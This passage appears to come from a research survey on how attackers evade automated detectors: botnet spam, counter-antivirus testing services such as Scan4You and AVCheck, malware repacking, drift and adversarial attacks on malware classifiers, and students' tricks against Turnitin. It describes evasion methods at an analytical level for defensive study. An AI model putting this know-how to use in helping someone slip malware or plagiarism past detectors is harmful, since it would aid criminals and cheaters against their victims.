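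The researchers could trace messages to botnets by their subject lines, because no two botnets used the same subject on the same day. Over the whole study, the average overlap in subject lines between botnets was 0.3%. Filling in templates had become a common method, but the botnets evidently shared few finished messages, even though five of them advertised the same online pharmacy.

A defender who watched the bots could react much sooner than one who waited for complaints. On a single day in September 2008, Srizbi sent 40,270 different links to pages that tried to infect visitors' computers. Six days later, none of them appeared on either of the two public blacklists that John and colleagues checked. They also forwarded samples of Srizbi's spam to a new Gmail account, where 79% reached the inbox. Two days later, Gmail did only 5% better. Forwarding may have made the spam harder for Gmail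 to detect, since the messages no longer came from infected computers. An add-on that compared incoming mail with Botlab's data cut the spam in one researcher's inbox by 76% in a week with no false positives, though one inbox is a very small trial.

Botlab could not match the other 21% of the university's spam to a botnet. Some of it may have come from botnets that the researchers had not captured, since they found new bots mainly through links in spam sent to the university. The rest may have come from people who used no botnet, and these studies contain little about them. Six botnets can send most of the world's spam even if most spammers never rent one. Someone who sends a few hundred carefully written phishing messages from a stolen account would barely appear in this data. That person would also have less use for a shared template and would leave defenders fewer samples to learn from.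 It is unknown whether such people swapped techniques or worked alone.

Large botnets also shared suppliers, which gave defenders another target. Several kept their control servers at McColo, an American hosting company. When McColo's internet providers cut it off in November 2008, the university's spam fell by almost 60%. By February 2009, spam was back to about 80% of its earlier level, because some operators had moved their bots to new servers and new botnets had appeared.

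## Shared services for testing malware against antivirus

Cutwail's customers could test their messages on one free program, SpamAssassin. Testing malware is harder because victims use dozens of different antivirus products. To learn which of them flag a new file, a malware author would have to install them all, keep them up to date and stop them from reporting the file to their vendors. A counter-antivirus service does this for many customers at once. For a fee, it tells a customer which of some 30 to 40 engines (the scanning programs inside antivirus products) flag the file, and it promises not to tell the vendors.

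### Public and secret scanners

Anyone can also check a file on a legitimate scanner. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) reports that VirusTotal, the most popular one, runs about 70 engines and receives over two million files a day. Researchers and system administrators use it to check whether suspicious files are malicious. VirusTotal stores every file, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame*, and subscribers to its feed can download anything users submitted in the last seven days. A malware author who tests there may therefore give antivirus vendors a sample before using it.

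Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, studied services that install malware on other people's computers for a fee. These services tell customers and partners to avoid free scanners, because a vendor that receives the file may add a signature for it. Van Liebergen and colleagues mention malware developers who still use VirusTotal, revising their files until no engine flags them.

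Antivirus vendors don't see this testing as long as the service's copies of their products can't report back, whereas a mail provider receives spammers' test messages itself. The customers only have to trust the operator, and don't have to pool their queries or even know of each other.

Customers of such a service share only test access, and each sees verdicts only on their own files. The service therefore helps them all find evasions faster without spreading any particular one. This is a problem for vendors because a signature for one customer's file may not detect another's.

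Passing the test does not guarantee that malware will evade detection later, though. Vendors keep updating their products, so a clean result can soon go out of date. Some products may also query their vendors' servers before classifying a file. If the testing service has cut that connection, a product could miss a file in the test and still catch it on a victim's computer.

### Scan4You

Scan4You started in 2009 and became the largest known service of this kind. According to *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, a 2018 report by the antivirus vendor Trend Micro, it used more than 35 engines and charged 15 cents per scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans. The lowest median number of tests in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments was 9,000. At Scan4You's monthly rate, that many scans would have cost $2.70.

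Trend Micro estimates that Scan4You earned about $15,000 a month in 2013, the equivalent of 500 monthly subscriptions. This was modest pay for maintaining around 40 antivirus products, and Trend Micro notes that click fraud and bank fraud are far more lucrative. Some gangs build scanners only for their own use. Rove Digital, an Estonian click fraud group, had one by 2009.

Scan4You also had a programming interface, which let other software submit files automatically. At least seven smaller services used this to resell its scans, some of them to Spanish or German speakers. The developer of Citadel, a toolkit for building malware, connected it to Scan4You so that everyone who used the toolkit could test their files without visiting the website.

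Much of the public evidence about Scan4You's customers comes from the trial of Ruslans Bondars, who designed and ran the service in Latvia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* summarises the testimony and court documents. The service had at least thousands of users. One customer's malware, Citadel, infected more than 11 million computers and caused over $500 million in fraud losses. Another customer tested malware that was later used to steal about 40 million credit and debit card numbers from shops across the United States, along with some 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million.

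A jury convicted Bondars in May 2018 of two counts of conspiracy and one of computer intrusion, and a judge sentenced him to 168 months in prison. The court put the losses at $20.5 billion. The trial is good evidence that serious criminals used Scan4You, but it doesn't show how much less damage they would have done without it. The people who stole from the retailer might have paid for a different scanner or set up a few antivirus products themselves.

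### What Trend Micro could see

Scan4You promised customers that it would send no reports to antivirus developers, but it did not fully keep that promise. In April 2012 it began checking web addresses as well as files. Malware authors need addresses for the pages that infect visitors and for the servers that control infected computers. Scan4You had to query Trend Micro's servers to find out whether Trend Micro already blocked an address, so Trend Micro could log every request.

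Trend Micro noticed this in the summer of 2012, while its researchers were following a gang that rented out a kit for infecting computers through web pages. Minutes before the gang used new addresses, computers in Latvia checked whether Trend Micro blocked those addresses. The same computers checked many other malicious addresses, including some the researchers had never seen. The computers also repeatedly checked a dummy address under Scan4You's own domain, apparently to test whether the service's scripts still worked.

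Malware authors usually ran these checks just before a campaign. Trend Micro says that in many cases it could block the new domains before anyone used them. This worked only for addresses, because Scan4You usually stopped its copy of the antivirus program from sending back information about files. Trend Micro does not say how many domains it blocked this way.

Two rivals, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, leaked address checks to Trend Micro in the same way. VirusCheckMate warned its customers that vendors would receive these checks, but its use still grew considerably in 2015. Customers may have thought that vendors would not look at the checks, or cared more about keeping their files secret.

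In 2017 the FBI arrested Bondars and his partner, Jurijs Martisevs, and the requests from Scan4You stopped on 9 May. Trend Micro expected the customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major rival still online. But the number of addresses that VirusCheckMate checked stayed about the same in May and June, so Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's customers had given up public testing services.

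The data do not really support such a broad conclusion. They cover a few weeks and one rival, and Trend Micro had only a sample of the requests. It could not have noticed customers who moved to VirusCheckMate just to scan files, or who built their own scanners. The company is also an interested party, because it had been giving the FBI information since 2014 and used its press release about the conviction to promote its products (Trend Micro, 2018).

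### The seizure of AVCheck

On 27 May 2025, US authorities working with Dutch and Finnish police seized a server and four domains belonging to AVCheck, another large testing service, and to linked crypting sites. Crypting software disguises malware so that antivirus programs have trouble recognising it. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, describes the sites as a single syndicate, so the same business sold both crypting and testing. Investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for, and linked the sites to ransomware groups, which lock up victims' data and demand payment.

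According to court papers described in The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, the FBI found that people behind the Ryuk ransomware used one of the crypting sites. It connected the same site to at least 37 other investigations by 29 of its field offices. It also linked someone involved in developing Ryuk to accounts at several testing and crypting services. If many customers have accounts at several services, closing one will not interrupt their testing for long.

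A shared service also collects evidence about its customers. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* reports that the investigation produced key evidence about AVCheck's administrators and users. According to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*, police obtained a database with email addresses and payment details. The Dutch police also set up a fake login page to confront and warn people who tried to use the service. The fake page may have done more lasting damage than taking the site offline, because customers now have reason to distrust its successors too.

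Little evidence exists on what happened after the seizure. eSentire's *Operation Endgame Disrupts AVCheck, Forces Threat Actors to Seek Alternatives* reports that criminals moved to similar services and lists five. One had advertised on a hacking forum 13 days before the seizure. Sellers of crypting software can also use scans from testing services as proof of quality. eSentire found one who advertised his software with a scan in which only one of 40 antivirus engines flagged the disguised file.

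eSentire sells security services and gives no figures for how many people moved, so its post mainly shows that alternatives were available. A customer who found one within days would have lost very little. It would also be difficult to measure the effect of the seizure on malware itself. CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025) counts it as the fourth major action against malware operations within a week. One of the others disrupted a password-stealing operation that had infected about 10 million systems.

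### How often malware changes its disguise

Malware distributors can avoid signatures by repacking, which uses a program to change a malware file's contents without changing what the malware does. Caballero and colleagues measured how often distributors repacked their malware by infiltrating four pay-per-install services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the services' software and used them to download more than a million files, of which 9,153 were distinct.

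In August 2010, distributors repacked each malware family (a group of related programs) every 11 days on average. For the ten families that the researchers downloaded most often, the average was 6.5 days. The table shows six of those ten families.

| Family | Purpose | Distinct files in August | Average days between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitysuite | Fake antivirus | 100 | 0.37 |
| Hiloti | Installing other malware | 43 | 0.76 |
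| Palevo2 | General-purpose botnet | 21 | 1.77 |
| Rustock | Spam | 15 | 2.12 |
| Gleishug | Click fraud | 15 | 3.57 |
| Nuseek | Click fraud | 2 | 14.08 |

Nuseek and a family that did not change all month raise the average to 6.5 days, so most of these distributors were faster than it suggests. Five of the ten changed at least once every 2.2 days. Securitysuite's distributors released a new version about every nine hours. Testing all 100 versions once would have cost them $15 at Scan4You's price for single scans.

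One of the four services, Zlob, could repack even faster. It let its partners request a fresh copy of the program that installs customers' malware. When Caballero and colleagues requested 27 copies in a row, they received 27 different files. They point out that attackers could use the same method to give every victim a unique file.

These figures measure how often distributors replaced their files, but not whether antivirus products had started to detect the old ones. Some distributors may have repacked on a fixed schedule as a precaution. The figures are also more than 15 years old.

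### How long new malware goes undetected

For a year from December 2020, van Liebergen and colleagues collected VirusTotal's reports on 235 million files, about 210 million of them new to the service. They found 600,000 files, or 0.3% of the new ones, that no engine flagged at first but at least four engines flagged later. The median delay was 7 days and the mean was 23.8 days. The delay was less than a day for only 12% of these files.

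A distributor who replaced such a file every two days would usually have stopped using it before four engines flagged it. If he kept it for 11 days, at least four engines would typically flag it for the last four days. This comparison is rough because the repacking rates are a decade older than the delays, and it applies only to files that every engine misses at first.

Most malicious files on VirusTotal are caught by at least one engine at first, because they resemble malware that the engines already know. But seven of the ten largest families of Windows malware there are worms or viruses, which produce huge numbers of variants, presumably without anyone testing each one. The proportion of files that no engine caught at first was much higher in some other families, including one that uses Office documents to download further malware, where it was 9.3%.

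The measured delays could be too long or too short. VirusTotal updates its verdict on a file only when it rescans it, so engines may have learned to detect some files well before the next scan recorded the change. People may also encounter malware before anyone submits it. Malicious files that also appeared on the computers of a large security vendor's customers reached VirusTotal a median of 4.4 hours later, and 12% of them took at least three months.

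The 0.3% is probably an underestimate. Van Liebergen and colleagues had only one report each for 82% of the files, so they could not tell whether the engines' verdicts on those files changed. They also found 190,000 files that no engine had flagged but that belonged to groups of similar, mostly malicious files.

Results are similar for files captured inside organisations. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) examined 2,940 malware samples and found that far fewer went undetected on VirusTotal months after capture than at the time of capture. Months later, the engines still missed 121 samples, and nobody had ever submitted another 122.

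A criminal who knows which antivirus product his target uses needs to evade only that product. The Justice Department's account suggests that this mattered to Scan4You's customers, who were especially interested in the products that protected major retailers, banks and government agencies. Studies of files that every engine missed leave out this kind of evasion.

More recent data confirm that some malware still gets past every engine. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. About 70 products all missed 6,315 of these files at first, but at least five unrelated products flagged each one in a later scan, 30 days or more after submission. The researchers set these files aside as a test for new detectors. Because of how they chose the files, the set can't be used to estimate how common such evasion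 is or exactly how long it lasts.

Joyce and colleagues then trained their own classifier on other files from the same collection and tested it on this evasive set. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every malicious file above every harmless one. The classifier scored 0.997 on ordinary malware but only 0.572 on the evasive files. Part of this drop comes from the mix of files, since half were malicious in the first test and only about 2% in the second. But the evasive files do seem unusually hard to detect, because the classifier still scored 0.899 in a third test, where under 1% of the files were malicious and the malware came from families it had never seen.

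The malware authors cannot have tested these files on this classifier, which did not exist yet. A disguise that works against existing antivirus products may therefore also work against a new detector, perhaps because both rely on similar features. But we do not know how many of these authors used a testing service, and some of the files may have escaped detection only because they were new.

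## How quickly malware classifiers go out of date

Some malware may escape every antivirus engine at first only because it is new. Concept drift can make a classifier less accurate even when attackers aren't trying to evade it. Researchers measure this loss by training a classifier on files from one period and testing it on later ones. They can also retrain it along the way to measure how much accuracy a defender recovers and how much effort that takes.

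### Two ways to overrate a classifier

Researchers usually score malware classifiers by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a test set has 900 legitimate apps and 100 malicious ones, and a classifier flags 80 apps, of which 60 are malicious. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 is 0.67 out of a possible 1.

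Published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers had reached 0.99 by 2018. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and Jordaney (2018) argued that unrealistic tests had inflated many of these scores, including some from their own earlier work, and identified two biases in the tests.

The ratio of malicious to legitimate files in a test can distort its results. Most estimates put malware at between 6% and 19% of Android apps, but some tests use a much higher share. If the researchers in the example kept all 100 malicious apps but only 11 of the legitimate ones, the classifier would still catch 60 malicious apps, and at the same error rate it would wrongly flag only about 0.24 legitimate ones. Precision would rise to 99.6% and F1 to 0.75, even though the classifier had not improved.

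The other bias concerns time. Researchers often shuffle files from all years and split them at random, so the classifier trains on close relatives of the malware in the test set, including some that appeared later and would not be available to a deployed classifier. A subtler mistake is to collect legitimate and malicious apps from different years, because the classifier may then learn to tell old apps from new ones.

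Pendlebury and colleagues tested classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, training on the first year and testing on the other two. Removing the biases lowered the performance of two well-known classifiers by up to half. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which extends that study under the same title, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. It tested Drebin, a linear classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions and the system functions it calls. With the years shuffled, Drebin scored 0.98 when 90% of the apps were malware and 0.85 when a realistic 10% were. When it was trained on 2014 and tested on the next four years, it scored 0.47.

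### Four years without an update

A single score for four years does not show when the classifier began to fail. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT, which averages the performance curve over the test periods. If P₁ to P_N are the scores in N successive months, then

AUT = [(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (P_{N−1} + P_N)/2] / (N − 1).

For monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, AUT is (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55)/3 = 0.70. The same scores in reverse order would also give 0.70, so it helps to calculate AUT for shorter periods as well.

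Without updates, Drebin's AUT was 0.50 over all 48 months. Year by year, it was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. Most of the loss came from malware that Drebin missed, since its AUT was 0.39 for recall and 0.75 for precision. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, had an overall AUT of 0.49. The neural network had seemed to age better than the older methods in the 2018 study, but this advantage disappeared over four years.

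Drebin's AUT stayed at about 0.74 in each of the first three quarters, then fell unevenly. Much later it recovered from 0.31 to 0.55 before dropping to 0.14 in the last quarter. The nine months of stability were long compared with the days between repacked versions of Windows malware. One likely reason for the difference is that attackers repack malware to evade signatures of particular files, whereas Drebin uses more general features that many apps share.

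Classifiers for other kinds of file seem to age more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained one on Windows programs from the first three months of 2017, and its AUT over the next 21 months was 0.80. A classifier for PDF files scored 0.97, though that test lasted only ten weeks.

### What retraining recovers and what it costs

Kan and colleagues then compared several ways of keeping the two Android classifiers up to date. The method that takes the most work is to label every new app and retrain each month. Active learning takes less work because the defender labels only the apps whose classification is least certain. The table shows the results over four years. The third column assumes that the defender labels 80 apps a day, which Kan and colleagues cite as an earlier estimate of what an average company could label by hand.

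| Share of new apps labelled | Labels needed | Days of labelling | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 25 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 126 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 252 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 629 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| All | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.794 | 0.819 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave almost half of the improvement that labelling all of them did, and labelling a quarter gave about nine-tenths. Labelling all four years of apps would have taken nearly seven years of daily work. Even with every app labelled, both classifiers scored lower than they did on shuffled data.

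Labelling 1% of files looks like little work here because the dataset is small. At VirusTotal, 1% of a day's files would be more than 20,000, or the daily work of at least 250 such companies. With active learning, the classifier may also never learn from a disguised file that it confidently classifies as clean, because the defender will not choose that file for labelling.

A defender can also refuse to decide uncertain cases. Kan and colleagues used Transcendent, a program that compares each app with the training examples of the class the classifier assigned it, and quarantines apps that fit poorly. It quarantined 29,391 apps for Drebin and 35,127 for DeepDrebin, or 15% and 17% of the total, and raised their AUT to 0.537 and 0.613. Somebody has to check quarantined apps by hand, and labelling only 20,127 apps for retraining had improved Drebin much more. But quarantine works before anyone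 has labelled new apps. In the first two years, and with a better mix of training data, it gave DeepDrebin an AUT of 0.804, slightly higher than active learning with a quarter of the labels.

Changing the mix of training data requires no additional labels, but F1 can be a poor guide to whether the change serves a defender's interests. When malware made up 55% of Drebin's training set instead of 10%, the classifier missed 2,842 fewer malicious apps over four years but wrongly flagged 8,852 more legitimate ones, or about three for each additional malicious app it caught. Its AUT barely changed, rising from 0.496 to 0.505, but an app store that had to handle the developers' complaints might not consider the two versions equally good.

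### Why labels set the update time

Labelling new files takes much longer than retraining a detector on them, so faster computers would do little to shorten the update time. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) updated a Windows malware detector every month with 500 newly labelled files. Retraining took about 14 minutes each time on one graphics card, but labelling the files by hand would take more than six days at 80 files a day. Li and colleagues call labelling the main obstacle, because an expert has to take each program apart or run it in a controlled environment and watch what it does.

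A defender can get labels faster by relying on antivirus products, but early verdicts are often wrong. Both TESSERACT studies labelled an app malicious if at least four engines on VirusTotal flagged it, and legitimate if none did. Under that rule, a new malicious file that no engine recognises is labelled legitimate. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that such files took a median of seven days to reach four detections. A defender who retrained within a day or two would therefore teach the classifier to treat the features that helped malware evade detection as signs of a legitimate file.

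Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, according to earlier research that Pendlebury and colleagues cite, and they ended their dataset in 2016 partly for this reason. Their labels, and those of the extended study, were therefore better than any a defender could have had at the time. The extended study's simulated defender retrained each month on verdicts that had had longer to settle than a real defender's would, so real monthly retraining would probably recover less than the table shows. Both studies also left out apps that only one to three engines flagged, which may have been among the hardest to classify.

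Redesigning the classifier seems to matter less than labelling new apps. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a classifier needs new features to keep up with new malware. They trained one on Android apps from the first three months of 2015 and tested it on later apps, up to the end of 2021. Its F1 declined without retraining, but stayed high when they retrained it each month on the latest three months of apps. Choosing 20,000 new features at each retraining made almost no difference compared with keeping the original 20,000.

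This is surprising, because the number of distinct features in their data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and by the end only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any recent app. Apparently the classifier could manage with those. Chen and colleagues give the example of ransomware that starts writing ten times as many files. A classifier that already counts file writes only has to learn the new number. However, this result assumed plenty of accurate labels, and updating the features began to help when the labels were less accurate.

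### Whether age makes a classifier easier to evade

An old classifier misses more malware than a new one, even when attackers don't disguise the malware. It might also be easier to fool deliberately, which would further help attackers when defenders update slowly. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tests this with Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven types of classifier on one year of apps at a time and tested them on apps from other years, some unmodified and some with features altered to cause errors. They computed the alterations using a simple substitute classifier, then tried them on the seven types they had trained.

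Accuracy on altered apps fell as the time between training and testing grew. The correlation between this gap and the loss of accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.76, depending on the data. But the loss includes apps that an old classifier would get wrong even if they were unaltered. In several set-ups, but not all, accuracy fell faster on altered apps than on ordinary ones, particularly for classifiers that used permissions and had trained on the earliest years.

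A better measure is how often the alteration turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For classifiers that used permissions and similar declared features, the median ratio of this rate in other years to the rate in the training year was 1.0. A typical classifier was thus no easier to fool on apps from another year, as long as it classified the unaltered apps correctly. The evidence that age makes evasion easier, beyond the ordinary loss of accuracy, is therefore weak.

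The evidence on retraining is also mixed. The table gives results for the same kind of features, recorded on real phones.

| Training data | Correct on ordinary apps | Correct on altered apps | Correct verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| All years so far, reduced to the size of one | 86.5% | 64.2% | 18.8% |
| Last three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 27.8% |

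Retraining on all earlier years made the classifiers slightly more accurate on altered apps, and the study concludes that it partly restores robustness. But the attack flipped a larger share of correct verdicts after every kind of retraining. For classifiers that counted an app's system calls, retraining on all earlier years also lowered accuracy on ordinary apps, from 78.2% to 69.3%. A drawback of learning from all past attacks is that old examples can lower accuracy if the behaviour they describe has disappeared.

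The figures should be read with caution. In the first row, accuracy fell by 26.5 percentage points, which cannot happen if the attack flipped only 18.2% of correct verdicts in the same tests. The mismatch may arise because the columns are medians or summarise different sets of tests. The researchers also altered only lists of features, without building working apps, so some of the successful alterations might be impossible in practice. They learned almost nothing from a second attack method because most of its changes vanished when they rounded the features to valid values.

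### Preparing for one attack at a time

Li and colleagues studied a detector that adapts to drift. It is trained on a large set of older files and a small set of recent ones to find features that work on both. Using Windows malware from March to December 2024, they updated the detector with files from one month and tested it on the next. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

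The researchers attacked the detector in two ways. In the first, the attacker knows everything about the detector and makes small changes to its numerical inputs. In the second, the attacker sees only the detector's score and rewrites parts of the malicious program without changing what it does. The researchers then tried to protect the detector by training it on correctly labelled examples of each attack. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how much unaltered malware the detector caught. "Strong" attacks on the input may change each number by up to four times as much as "weak" ones.

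| Attack used in training | Success of strong input attack | Success of program attack | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Weak input attack | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Strong input attack | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Program attack | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Training on one attack gave little or no protection against the other. It also protected poorly against a stronger version of the same attack. Training on weak changes cut the success rate of weak attacks to 3.2%, but three-quarters of the strong attacks still worked. If attackers share several techniques, a defender may need samples of each.

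When Li and colleagues rewrote only the recent malware for training, the time for each update tripled to about 46 minutes and ordinary detection hardly changed. Rewriting the older malware as well reduced the attack's success only a little further, to 3.2%, but each update took more than 18 hours and the detector caught just 31.3% of unaltered malware.

The input attack always evaded the unprotected detector, but it only changes the detector's input numbers and doesn't produce a program that runs, which makes the result less alarming. The program attack is more realistic, but it needs the detector's exact scores, which an antivirus product may not reveal. Ordinary misses were also more common in this test than successful program attacks. The program attack succeeded against 12.9% of the malware it was tried on, whereas the detector missed almost 30% of the next month's malware without any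 attack. The two percentages are not fully comparable, since Li and colleagues attacked only files that every version of the detector had caught, which were probably the easiest to detect.

### Looking for files that seem unfamiliar

A defender can label only a few files, so it might use a second program to pick out the ones that look least like the training data. An attacker then has to fool the classifier and also avoid looking unusual to the second program. Yang, Lie and Papernot simulated this with Windows and Android files in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In their simulation, the defender inspects the 500 most unusual files in a month's batch of several thousand and needs about another month to retrain.

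In the simulation, the attacker knows a tenth of the training data and looks for one change that works on any malicious file. Attackers could easily share such a change, although the simulation has only one attacker. For Windows malware, the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features without risking damage to the file.

Larger changes to a file generally worked better against the classifier alone, but only up to a point when the classifier was combined with a drift detector called CADE. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known class, and a heavily altered file can end up far from all of them. The classifier labels such a file clean, but it is so unusual that an analyst inspects it.

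Transcendent, the program that Kan and colleagues used for quarantine, lacked this advantage. In this experiment it measured how far a file was from the boundary between malicious and clean, so it treated a file far on the clean side as safe even if the file was unusual in other ways. Attackers could therefore still evade it by making large changes. Whether a drift detector helps against evasion depends on what it treats as unusual.

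Yang and colleagues did not test what happens when many attackers use the same change. If thousands of files stood out in the same way, they could fill all 500 places on the analyst's list and keep other files from being checked. But an analyst who noticed what the files had in common could write one rule to block them all.

### Telling drift from deliberate adaptation

A classifier can lose accuracy because Android changes, because legitimate apps change, because criminals turn to new kinds of fraud, or because malware authors disguise their files. Only the last is evasion. Chen and colleagues mention both "organic changes" and "adversarial adaptations" as sources of drift but do not separate them. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* treats all changes in its historical data as natural, including changes in malware families, although malware authors may have made some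 of them to avoid detection.

False positives can help show whether classifiers go out of date for reasons other than evasion, since malware authors do not control what legitimate apps look like. Without updates, Drebin wrongly flagged 596 legitimate apps in the first two years of testing and 2,605 in the next two. The later period probably had nearly twice as many apps, which would explain only part of the increase. The rest suggests that legitimate apps had changed too. However, Kan and colleagues saw no clear decline in performance on legitimate apps except in the 39th month, so that one unusual month may account for much of the increase.

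A change in how researchers collect data can also look like adaptation by malware authors. In the Windows data that both Kan's and Chen's groups used, F1 dropped sharply at the start of 2018 and stayed lower because the people who compiled the dataset had deliberately included harder-to-detect malware in that year's files.

A vendor could better separate drift from attackers' adaptation by training two classifiers on the same files and keeping one secret. Drift should harm both about equally, while attackers can test their files only on the public one. The difference between the two classifiers' declines would probably understate adaptation, because disguises that work on one classifier often work on others. The vendor could also release updates on random dates. If malware changed soon after each release, drift would be an unlikely explanation. Logs of attackers' tests, like the address checks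 that Trend Micro recorded, would be more direct evidence of adaptation.

Showing that attackers had learned from each other would be harder still. Researchers would need to know who made each file and when each author first used a disguise. Even if the same disguise appeared in two malware families within a week, both authors might have bought it from the same crypting service. The datasets in these studies contain features, dates and verdicts, but no record of whether an author tested a file or told anyone about the result. They therefore cannot be used to estimate spread time or how much of the measured loss of accuracy, if any, is due to sharing.

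## Plagiarism checkers that match text

Universities use plagiarism checkers to find copied passages in students' work. Teachers have described how they discovered their students' tricks for evading the checkers, and Turnitin, the company behind the best-known one, publishes dated notes on its updates. We can learn more from these accounts than from the malware datasets about how evasion spreads, but much less about how well it works. There are no monthly scores for plagiarism checkers like those Kan and colleagues calculated for malware classifiers.

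### How a checker arrives at its score

A text-matching checker splits a submission into overlapping sequences of words and looks up each one in an index of web pages, publications and earlier student papers. Turnitin reports the result as a similarity score, which is the number of matching words divided by the total number of words.

Suppose a checker uses three-word sequences and its index contains only the sentence "The old bridge fell into the river last night." A student who copies it scores 100%. If he changes "fell" to "collapsed", the three sequences containing that word no longer match, but the other four still cover eight of the nine words, so the score is 89%. If he also changes "river" to "water", only "the old bridge" still matches, and the score drops to 33% even though seven of the nine words are unchanged.

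Shorter word sequences would be harder to break up, but they would match more often by chance. Thousands of unrelated texts contain "into the river", and jargon already produces matches in essays that aren't plagiarized.

The checker reports a score without blocking anything, and a teacher decides what to do. Turnitin advises against judging plagiarism by the percentage alone. To evade the checker, a student therefore needs a score low enough that the teacher won't look further. But a score of exactly zero may seem odd to a careful teacher, because Turnitin expects at least 1% of a well-referenced paper to match something.

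Turnitin usually keeps the papers that students submit, and by June 2025 it had 1.9 billion of them. A finished essay is therefore of little use to other students once someone has handed it in, but they can still use the same evasion technique or tool.

Checkers also miss much undisguised copying because the source is not in their index. HTW Berlin's *Results of the Plagiarism Detection System Test 2010* reports that the best of 26 systems found only 70% of the plagiarism. According to Higher Ed Dive, Susan Schorn of the University of Texas at Austin tested Turnitin in 2007 and again in 2015, with similarly poor results. In another trial, using essays assembled from 37 known sources, the software found 15 of them, partially found six and missed 16. It recognised a Wikipedia passage after simple word substitutions, but missed three others with more extensive changes. Poor results on test essays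 do not show that students had become better at evasion.

### The Turnitoff paper

In 2010 James Heather, a computing lecturer at the University of Surrey, published a paper called "Turnitoff" about a weakness in how checkers read files. A teacher reads an essay on screen or on paper, but the software checks text it extracts from the file, which can differ from what the teacher sees. *Plagiarism software can be beaten by simple tech tricks* (Fearn, 2011) reports that Heather described several ways to change the extracted text without changing how the essay looked. The checker would then find no matches, however much the student had copied.

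As a fix, Heather also proposed that the checker make an image of each page and read the text from it with optical character recognition (OCR), much as spam filters had done with image spam. The checker would then read the same text as the teacher, so alterations inside the file would make no difference. OCR takes extra computing time, but Heather pointed out that free programs were available.

A spokesman for Turnitin told Fearn that the tricks required a high level of technical skill, but that the company was working to detect students' use of them. Detecting individual tricks is a weaker defence than OCR, because a new trick of the same kind may get through. Students would need less skill if somebody built a tool to apply the tricks, but Fearn mentions no such tool and no student who had used the tricks, so Heather may have published the weakness before anyone exploited it.

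It is hard to say how long the repair took. By February 2019 Turnitin was warning teachers about papers that looked like attempts to lower the score artificially. That month it fixed a fault that had attached the warning to some papers written entirely in Japanese. In March 2019 it explained that it still had to extract a document's text before it could produce a similarity report. On 4 August 2020 it introduced flags for substituted characters and hidden text.

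The flags came nine and a half years after Fearn's article, but that gap doesn't measure how long Turnitin took to update. The flags cover tricks that are related to Heather's but may not be the same, and Turnitin may have made earlier changes without announcing them. It is unclear whether Turnitin ever adopted OCR for this purpose.

Turnitin said it had seen people promoting the two tricks on social media, so public sharing had informed the defender as well as attackers. Turnitin did not say when it first noticed the tricks. It warned teachers that a flag does not necessarily indicate a problem. A mathematics essay, for example, might contain Greek letters for good reason.

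Much of the advice that students share may be bad. In *Can Students Trick Turnitin?*, a post on Turnitin's blog, Campbell writes that the company has come across hundreds of rumoured tricks. She attributes most of them to essay mills, which sell essays and want to attract students. She offers no evidence for this, and Turnitin has an interest in telling its customers that the tricks fail. But at least one trick on her list depends on a setting that only the teacher can change. An essay mill can profit from advice whether or not it works, as could whoever wrote Cutwail's manual.

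### Paraphrasing tools

Rewording an essay by hand takes time, but free websites will do it automatically. Many of these tools were built to get past a different classifier. Website owners used "article spinners" to republish other people's text without search engines recognising it as a duplicate. Students could then use the same programs against plagiarism checkers, without having to discover an evasion themselves.

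Some teachers learned of paraphrasing tools much later than their students did. Retraction Watch's *A troubling new way to evade plagiarism detection software* (2017) describes how a student asked Ann Rogerson, a senior lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, whether the tools were allowed, and Rogerson had never heard of them. The student knew about them from another student, who had run a journal article through one for a group assignment. The rest of his group questioned his contribution because it did not make sense, and rejected it. Other teachers discovered the tools while following an online forum about ways to cheat.

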